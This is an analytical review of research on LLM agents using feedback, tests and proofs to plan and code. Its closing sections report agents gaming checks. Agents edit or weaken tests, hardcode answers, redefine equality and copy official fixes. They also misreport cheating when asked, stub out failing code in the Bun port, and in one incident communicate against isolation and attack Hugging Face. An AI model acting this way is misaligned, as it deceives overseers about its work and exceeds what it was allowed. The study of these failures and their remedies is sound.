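The study was a response to *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles beyond a certain size. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) blame these failures on the test conditions, which required the models to write every move as text and didn't let them run code. With 13 disks, the answer alone would fill a typical output limit of 64,000 tokens. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the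 time has only a 44% chance of completing all 8,191 moves.

These objections are reasonable for 13 disks, but they don't explain why models fail with eight disks. Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move, so the eight-disk answer would take about 2,000 tokens, and the same 99.99% accuracy would give a 97% chance of success.

Khan and colleagues' more interesting evidence comes from River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who can be left with whom. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes labeled solvable versions impossible. The researchers then let it run Python code on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method was wrong, but it wrote a simulation that exposed the failure, then switched to a method that passed. Given the same tool and puzzle,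 GPT-4o used Python to carry out a flawed plan and never detected the flaw.

This evidence consists of a few ChatGPT conversations, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It also doesn't contradict Su and colleagues' result, because running Python is very different from moving one disk at a time. On the smaller puzzles, both models typically wrote a Python program to search for the answer. On the large one, o4-mini wrote a Python verifier that tested its whole plan. GPT-4o could have done the same but didn't, which shows that a model with access to a tool won't always use it to check its work.

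### When the agent has to discover the rules

Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing all come with complete rules. But an agent that doesn't know how its environment works depends on observation, so it also has to choose what to observe.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on grid maps that they could see only one square at a time. Each map contained tasks with meaningless names, some of which the agent had to finish before others. The researchers counted a move as an error if no sensible strategy would include it, for example if the agent moved away from every useful square or circled through familiar ones. They called the error an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new at that point, and an exploitation error if it needed to use something it had already found.

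Exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in the models' success rates, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. This is partly because an agent in this test can't finish a task it hasn't found. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time on these unfamiliar maps.

The weaker models improved greatly with a better harness, meaning the software that surrounds the model. Park and colleagues had the harness keep a record of the squares and tasks the agent had already seen:

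| Model | Success without the record | Success with the record | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | from 92.5 to 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | from 94.3 to 68.0 |

The record contained only information the models had already received but had failed to keep track of, with no verdict on the agent's choices. A similar record might have helped with the loops in the Tower of Hanoi, although Su and colleagues' models could also see their whole history and still repeated themselves. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration also raised GPT-4.1's success from 63% to 80%.

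A score for each attempt is not always enough to guide an agent either. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple scripted strategies consistently beat language models on tasks where the agent has a limited number of tries to find the best result. In one task, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape and learns the height of each point it tries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby. Because the model had a progress signal throughout, this weakens Göbel and colleagues' suggestion that such a signal is the main thing missing.

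Searching becomes harder when the feedback is noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory with a fixed number of measurements, where a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. Three of the five models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates they had already measured. On an artificial landscape, another model made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five chose worse candidates than a basic scripted strategy did. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better. As with the maps, the models struggled partly because they lost track of their options.

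Training that improves planning can make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an environment a model discovers when it has no task to complete. After reinforcement learning that rewarded completing tasks, Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. This is only one small model, but the result makes sense because a reward for finishing a task doesn't encourage exploration beyond what the task needs.

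### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses compared with people playing for the first time.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether agents do better if they turn their observations into a program that simulates the game. He ran OpenAI's Codex coding agent on the 25 public games in four versions:

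- **Notes:** The agent described the game's rules in words. It could write temporary scripts but didn't have to maintain a simulation.
- **Program:** It also maintained a program that simulated the game.
- **Simplified:** It also received regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- **Verified:** It also had tools that replayed its past actions in the simulation and compared every predicted screen with the real one.

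The tools in the verified version use state feedback to check the agent's theory of the game, not its plan. A mismatch proves the theory wrong, but a theory that fits everything that has happened so far may still be wrong about a move the agent hasn't tried.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
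| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

The verified version scored highest in every row, which is some evidence that checking a theory against past observations helps. It also used about two to three times as many tokens as the notes version, by Rodionov's weighted count. The notes version was never more than about 13 points behind, while a better model and more reasoning effort raised the notes version's score by more than 60 points. Writing a program without verifying it lowered GPT-5.5's score. The strongest model completed all 183 levels using only notes, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

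The verified agents received templates and other helper programs as well as the replay tools, so the replay tools may not explain all of the difference in scores. The agents that kept notes could write their own checks. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, and individual runs varied a lot. In one game, the verified version with GPT-5.5 scored 85.9 at a lower effort setting but 4.8 at extra high effort. Rodionov's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol also used updated software, so the last two rows of the table aren't directly comparable with the others.

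GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so their training may have included information about the games. The benchmark's creators consider the public games an easier demonstration set and keep other games hidden to test whether agents generalise. Rodionov had no access to the hidden games, so his near-perfect scores may not carry over to games that are new to a model.

Each row of the table keeps the model and its reasoning effort the same, so differences within a row come from the harness or from chance. The same harness may help in one setting and hinder in another, so credit can't be divided neatly between model and harness. Compared with the program version, the prompts to simplify lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 3 points at high effort but raised it by about 8 at extra high effort. The drop is small enough that it could be chance, but Rodionov had expected that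 repeated rewriting might harm an agent that hasn't yet formed a stable theory of the game.

A harness may also help without supplying any new verdicts. In a later test, Rodionov sped up the game software and had the harness ask an agent that kept failing a level what it might have overlooked. The verified version's score with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort rose from 74.8 to 82.0, though he didn't test the two changes separately. The question contained no new information about the game, so if it was responsible for the gain, it may have worked like Park and colleagues' record, by getting the model to use what it had already seen. This would support premise 4's claim that a composite system can escape limits of the model alone, but the gain wouldn't come from verification.

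## Code execution, compilers and test suites

Programming is the best case for premise 2. The agents in Blocksworld had to judge for themselves whether a move brought the goal closer, but a coding agent can run its program and learn within seconds whether it gives the right answer for a particular input. Version control stores earlier copies of every file, so the agent can undo its edits, and a faulty edit doesn't reach users until someone releases the program.

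### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a hotel's booking program counts the nights of a stay by taking the day of the month on which the guest leaves and subtracting the day on which the guest arrived. This works for stays within one month. Then a guest who stays from 30 January to 2 February gets a bill for −28 nights, and the hotel asks a coding agent to fix the program. The agent might go through these steps:

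1. It writes a test that expects three nights for this stay and runs it on the old program. The test fails with the answer −28. This confirms the bug and shows that the test can detect it, but leaves open whether other stays go wrong too.
2. It changes the program to add 30 days whenever the two dates are in different months. It also misspells a name, so the compiler rejects the program and points to the line. The mistake is certain and easy to fix, but it has nothing to do with counting nights.
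3. It corrects the spelling, and the program compiles. This establishes only that the computer can run it.
4. It runs all the tests. The hotel's existing tests, which cover stays within one month, still pass, so the edit hasn't broken those cases. The new test fails with an answer of two nights, so the edit is wrong if the test is right.
5. It reads the failure. The answer is one night short and January has 31 days, so the agent adds 31 instead of 30. Every test passes.

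The program still charges a guest who stays from 29 April to 2 May for four nights instead of three, because it counts 31 days in April. Every test result the agent received was accurate, but the final pass showed only that the program worked for the dates in the tests.

The failures were more useful than the pass. The answer of two nights showed the agent how far off it was, which pointed to the cause. In a large project, the number of failing tests also gives a rough measure of progress. Göbel and colleagues thought their Blocksworld agent lacked this kind of outside signal.

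### Programs that do the planning

A language model that can run code can also get around its planning limits by writing a program that searches for a plan, instead of writing the plan itself. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B often made mistakes in such programs. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues tested whether unit tests can catch such mistakes.

In this system, the model writes two functions for each kind of puzzle. The successor function lists every state that one action can lead to, and the goal test checks whether the puzzle is solved. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to find a solution. Breadth-first search, for example, checks every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on, so the first solution it finds is the shortest. If both functions are correct, the plan is too, and the same functions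 work for every puzzle of that kind.

The researchers ran the functions on small cases with known answers and sent any failure back to the model. In the Game of 24, for instance, a goal test that accepts the numbers 24 and 1 is wrong, because the player still has a number left to use. They also tried a quick check of every step in a trial search. In the Game of 24, each step must leave one fewer number, and in Sokoban no two objects may share a square.

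Five models each wrote code for five kinds of puzzle, making five attempts at each kind. With the quick check, the best attempt solved every test puzzle in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and puzzle. The models needed between 2 and 10 calls on average, including the calls that wrote the first version.

A user who has only the unit tests can't tell which of several passing attempts is the best, so the averages are a better guide to how far a pass can be trusted. In three of the five kinds of puzzle, code that passed all the tests and the quick check solved everything. The other two were Blocksworld and Sokoban:

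| Model | Blocksworld, first version | Blocksworld, passed tests and quick check | Sokoban, passed tests only | Sokoban, passed tests and quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 53% | 100% | 20% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 76% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 79% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 86% | 95% | 73% |

Feedback from tests clearly helped, but in Sokoban two models wrote code that passed every unit test and solved none of the problems. Llama 3.1 70B's code checked for walls but not for other stones, so the player could push one stone onto another. In Blocksworld, three models wrote code that didn't require the hand to be empty before unstacking a block, so a block already in the hand could vanish. The quick check usually improved results, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse with it in Sokoban. That may be chance, because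 each average comes from at most five attempts.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing tests can't guarantee soundness, and they validated every solution separately. They also kept the puzzles small, because searching large ones takes too long without guidance, which usually comes from a heuristic that estimates how many actions remain.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write planning heuristics. For each domain, they asked a model for 25 versions, ran them all on training problems and kept the one that solved the most. The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds one for each misplaced block and two more for every block on top of it.

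In the three-block tower, counting completed subgoals gave the same score to B on C, which is two actions from the goal, and A on B, which is six actions away. R1's rule scores the first state 1, because only A is misplaced, and the second 3, because B is misplaced and has A on top of it. Both estimates are too low, but they lead the search to the state closer to the goal.

A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with R1's heuristics and 243 with a standard heuristic that works in any domain. Even in a much faster C++ planner, the best of six general heuristics solved 324. The strongest heuristics that other researchers had trained for specific domains solved 371. The Blocksworld training problems had at most 29 blocks, while the test problems had up to 488. All the experiments cost about $7 in total. But in Floortile, where robots paint a floor, R1's heuristics solved 4 problems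 and the standard one solved 10.

In this system a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner takes the actions from the PDDL description. The training problems show which heuristics make the search too slow. In Cao and colleagues' system, the model also writes the rules of the puzzle, so its mistakes can make an impossible plan look correct. The amount of checking the model's code needs therefore depends on which part of the planner the model writes.

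*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the method to problems with numerical quantities, including some that are hard to express in PDDL. The generated heuristics matched the best planners in many cases.

The search algorithm arguably does the planning in all of these systems, but these algorithms are decades old and free to use. A model that can write the missing parts therefore has a planner wherever it can run code. This supports premise 4 for problems whose rules someone can write down.

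### How far the coding loop reaches

The research organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

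METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that it scores automatically, so the trend may not apply to work that is hard to check. The trend also doesn't show how much agents gain from feedback, because METR doesn't compare agents that can run code with agents that can't.

A single large project shows more clearly what tests contribute. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in its coding agent, Claude Code. Bun's creator, Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

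Up to 64 copies of the model worked at the same time. One copy translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. None of the code worked at first. After the copies sorted out the dependencies between its parts, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's test suite and worked through the failures.

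The port depended on this test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does, so the same tests worked for the Zig and Rust versions. The suite has about 60,000 tests, which contain well over a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

The agents could easily check their work only because the Bun team had already built the test suite. The old program also defined most of what the new one should do. A team building something new would have to decide what the program should do and write tests for those decisions.

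Compiling was a much weaker check. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Even the full test suite missed mistakes. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. In one, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs. The Zig code looked almost the same, but it always ran the step.

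Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, gives his main objection to the port in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should catch everything in a million lines of unreviewed code. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, since copies of the model reviewed all of it and Sumner read parts himself, but the regressions show that Kelley is right about the tests. People had written them with the old program's likely failures in mind, and a translation can fail in new ways.

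Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the team changed some so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, and some changes may have been reasonable. One test expected Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version couldn't handle that many. The Rust version could read the file, so it failed the test.

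Later reports are mostly favourable. Willison (2026) found evidence in July that his copy of Claude Code already contained the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the Rust version behaved better than the previous stable release but said that the translated code still needed review. The first stable version came out on 20 August.

The release notes from Bun (2026) also give results on tests from Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace. Bun passed 403 of 415 tests for Node's web-server module but only 28 of 81 for its test-running module. These tests are a more independent check because Node's developers wrote them for their own program, but they measure compatibility with Node, not the quality of the translation.

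### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects that AI companies have used to compare coding agents. Epoch AI explains that each problem comes with tests that should start passing after the fix and tests that should keep passing. In the hotel example, the agent had one new test that should start passing and the hotel's existing tests, which should keep passing.

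In early 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 of its problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of the 138 problems. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected others that worked. For another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description didn't mention.

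These tests are incomplete verifiers because they reject some correct solutions. They understate agents' abilities, and an agent may abandon a good solution when it fails one of these tests. But they don't make a passing result less trustworthy.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. Problems with flawed tests are more likely to be in that group. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would still be flawed, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

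The audit also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, because it focused on problems that models often failed. Such tests are easiest to find among problems that models appear to solve.

### Tests that accept bad work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes closer to measuring this fault. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

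Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them judge human-written changes and used those judgments to adjust the result. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

A summary on daily.dev lists three reasons maintainers rejected changes: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main thing the change was for. Because maintainers can reject code that works but is badly written, the share of passing changes that were faulty is probably well below half, though still large enough for maintainers to name faults as a reason.

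METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human developer would. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Newer agents might do much better if they got a maintainer's comments, but a person would then be supplying the missing verification. That takes far more work than running a test, so the improvement would only weakly support premise 2.

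Human review is also hard to scale up. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts more than 5,000 open pull requests in the Bun project and quotes Sumner as saying that most now come from Claude prompting Claude. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Checking may be holding releases back, but developers may also be short of ideas that users want, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

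### Tests that the agent writes itself

When a project has few tests, the agent can write more. In the hotel example, the agent's own test caught its first wrong fix. Running that test on the old program was a useful precaution, because a test that passes both before and after a change is no evidence that the change fixed anything.

An agent's code and tests may share a misunderstanding, so that wrong code passes. Suppose the bug report doesn't give the right number of nights, and the agent wrongly assumes that the hotel also charges for the day of departure. It would write a test that expects four nights for the three-night January stay, then a program that passes this test. An agent may also weaken a test to get a pass, but an honest misunderstanding can let the same wrong code through.

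A second copy of the model can help review code if it doesn't see the first copy's reasoning. In the Bun port, such reviewers caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. But both copies had the same training, so they may miss the same errors.

The agent can also test general rules, as Cao and colleagues did when they checked that no two objects in Sokoban shared a square. Two rules would be enough for the hotel:

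- A stay that ends the day after it begins is one night.
- Splitting a stay into two parts doesn't change the total number of nights.

The faulty program breaks the first rule on 30 April, when it counts a stay until 1 May as two nights. A test can check this rule for every day of the year without anyone working out the answers in advance.

### Proofs

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof can cover every possible input. The agent would write a proof that its program always follows the two rules and submit it to a proof checker. An accepted proof would show that the program counts nights correctly, because only one way of counting satisfies both rules. The checker would reject every faulty proof, which makes it close to the ideal verifier for an unreliable generator.

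The Rust compiler already does something like this for one class of errors. It rejects ordinary Rust code that might use memory after the program has released it. Mistakes of this kind had caused many of Bun's crashes and were a main reason for the port. But programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to lift some of the restrictions, and Sumner says that about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked this way. In one error that the reviewing agents caught, the Rust code released memory that a C library was still using. The compiler had accepted this code because it doesn't check what the library does.

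Few programs have a specification as short as the hotel's two rules, and Bun could not be described so briefly. Its test suite is probably the closest thing it has to a full description. To prove the whole program correct, a team would first have to write a full description in formal terms, which could take longer than the port did.

A proof also can't show that the specification is what people want. Aristotle, for example, solved a weaker problem than Erdős had intended. The hotel's two rules imply that a guest who arrives and leaves on the same day has stayed zero nights, because adding such a stay to the start of another must not change the total. If the hotel's policy is to charge these guests for one night, a program proved to follow the two rules will charge them nothing.

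## When an agent passes the check without doing the task

The agent that fixed the hotel's booking program was trying to count nights correctly, and its mistakes went undetected only because no test happened to cover them. An agent that will try anything to pass is a harder case, because it may find out which incorrect programs pass the tests and write one of those.

### How selection changes what a pass means

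Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task. Ten are correct, one is wrong but exploits a flaw in the tests, and the other 989 are wrong and fail. Eleven programs pass, and 91% of those are correct, so the tests look reliable.

If training or search raises the number of exploits from 1 to 50 in every 1,000 programs, while the number of correct programs stays at 10, only 17% of the 60 programs that pass are correct. A developer who tracks only the pass rate would see it rise from 1.1% to 6%, although the model does the task no more often than before.

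The same tests now accept 5% of wrong programs, up from 0.1%. This share, f in the earlier formula, depends on which wrong answers the verifier receives as well as on the verifier itself, so a figure measured on ordinary candidates stops applying once candidates are selected for passing.

Exploits do this damage only if they spread faster than correct solutions. If both became 50 times as common, 91% of the passing programs would still be correct. But exploits can spread faster, because a trick like deleting the failing test can work on many tasks, while a correct program for one task rarely solves another. When a model can't solve a task at all, training on that task can reinforce only exploits, because nothing else earns a reward.

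There is some evidence that training makes agents exploit checks more often. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports a rate of 0% for the newest Claude models on the same benchmark. Those models have presumably had reinforcement learning too, so the increase isn't inevitable.

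Search can favour exploits even without any training. Zhao and colleagues had agents build large programs while repeatedly running a set of visible tests, then graded the results with hidden tests. One task was to write a C compiler. An agent first wrote a genuine compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. Later in the run, it wrote a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. The search kept this program because it scored 97% on the visible tests, although it scored 0% on the hidden ones.

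### Accidents, exploits and interference

A wrong program can pass in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. In the hotel example, they might look like this:

| How the wrong program passes | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The program counts 31 days in April, and no test covers April | More tests |
| Exploit | The program recognises the dates in the tests and returns stored answers | Tests the agent can't see |
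| Interference | The agent changes a test so that it expects the wrong number of nights | Tests the agent can't edit |

Exploits and interference are forms of gaming the check. An accident isn't, but it can be hard to tell apart from an exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls every pass without a real solution "unearned", and counts it as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it chose to, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Two of the researchers sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and the same researcher judged the other eight more harshly each time.

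Zhao and colleagues define "reward hacking" less strictly, as the whole difference between scores on visible and hidden tests, although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together, such as a database that could join two tables or group results but couldn't do both in one query. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't proof of gaming, which seems right. Honest mistakes of this kind may explain why Zhao and colleagues found larger differences for weaker models, since weaker programmers make more of them.

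### How often agents game the check

Gaming is easiest to count when agents cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. One version changes a single test to require a wrong answer. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both. Agents had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly broken the instructions.

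GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one test was wrong, but only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong test. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer the second time. GPT-5 once redefined "equals" so that a value counted as equal to any text.

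In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that an agent may reasonably treat an impossible assignment as broken and try to repair it. This defence would be fair if agents reported their repairs, but most don't seem to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which also used impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs. Across three models, agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 runs with cheating. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers described dilemmas to it, so its stated views were a poor guide to its behaviour.

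CheatBench uses tasks that look possible and plants an opportunity to cheat in each. In one, the agent enters a contest to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image file points to another file with the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating only if it tries to read the coordinates, not if it just notices the pointer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the nine agents' scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities than several newer models, and cheated less often when they found one.

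These agents sometimes understood what people wanted and did something else. Claude Opus 5, whose task was to design a protein, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

Planted opportunities may be more tempting than those in ordinary work, so audits of normal benchmark runs are a useful comparison. Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of real software tasks, they compared successive models:

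| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was copying the official fix from the project's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible to the agent. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench, where Luo and colleagues report a maximum of 13%.

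The drop in the newest models is large, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better behaviour, because the models may not all have had the same access to the history or the internet. On CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate is 0% on software tasks, but 90% on mathematical research and 100% on tedious calculations. Any improvement in its behaviour may therefore be limited to a well-known kind of cheating.

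*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes too broadly, from tests on twenty coding tasks, that recent Claude models no longer pass checks without doing the task. Its baseline was Claude Opus 4.8, and Luo and colleagues cite an audit that found a version of that model looked up the official solution in 57% of 731 runs.

### How well the remedies work

Zhong and colleagues measured several remedies on their impossible tasks, all with contradictory tests:

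| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions are easy to add, but their effect is hard to predict. Phan and colleagues added reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to their tasks. These could reduce cheating substantially but didn't end it, and one even raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score.

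Hiding the tests brought cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. This is a serious problem for the argument from feedback, because tests can't guide an agent that can't see them. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped them from tampering with the tests, but didn't prevent other exploits. Letting agents submit several times and see which tests failed raised their pass rate on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

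A developer can also show the agent some tests and hold others back, as Zhao and colleagues did. This reveals exploits like the stored compiler outputs, but only after the agent has written them. Adding harder tests to the visible set didn't reliably reduce the difference between visible and hidden scores, which fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

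Agents also must not be able to reach hidden material. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which making the environment more secure reduced exploits by 87.7%. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a solution in one project's version history, and the original exploit stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed the copy, no agent reached the material in the new runs. A repair therefore needs testing with agents that are free to look for other ways to reach the material.

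A second check can look for cheating in work that passes the first. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review the agents' work, and the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. The models sometimes accepted excuses for the cheating, such as the claim that the code had to stay compatible with older versions.

In the example with 10 correct programs and 50 exploits, a reviewer that catches 65% of the exploits and never rejects a correct program raises the correct share of passes from 17% to 36%. If it catches 89%, the share rises to about 65%. It would have to catch 98% to restore the original share of 91%. A second reviewer would help if it caught exploits that the first one missed. If developers also train the agent to pass the reviewers, they select for exploits that the reviewers miss, so the measured detection rates no longer apply.

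Human audit is also imperfect, since the two researchers who labeled cases in Luo and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed. Because it is slow, people could audit a sample and leave the rest to a model. The study's automated judges matched the human labels in all 31 cases where the two researchers agreed. That is encouraging, but a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still have about a 20% chance of matching all 31.

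Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time.

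### What a gamed pass says about ability

Gaming the test makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited the test.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats such runs:

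| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That may underestimate the model, which might have done some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several long tasks, which matter most for an estimate this large. Counting those runs as successes measures how long a task the model can pass by any means, including cheating. Cheating on a 200-hour task might take only minutes, so the resulting figure of 270 hours doesn't show that the model can do weeks of work. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

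Sometimes, though, gaming a check takes great effort and skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

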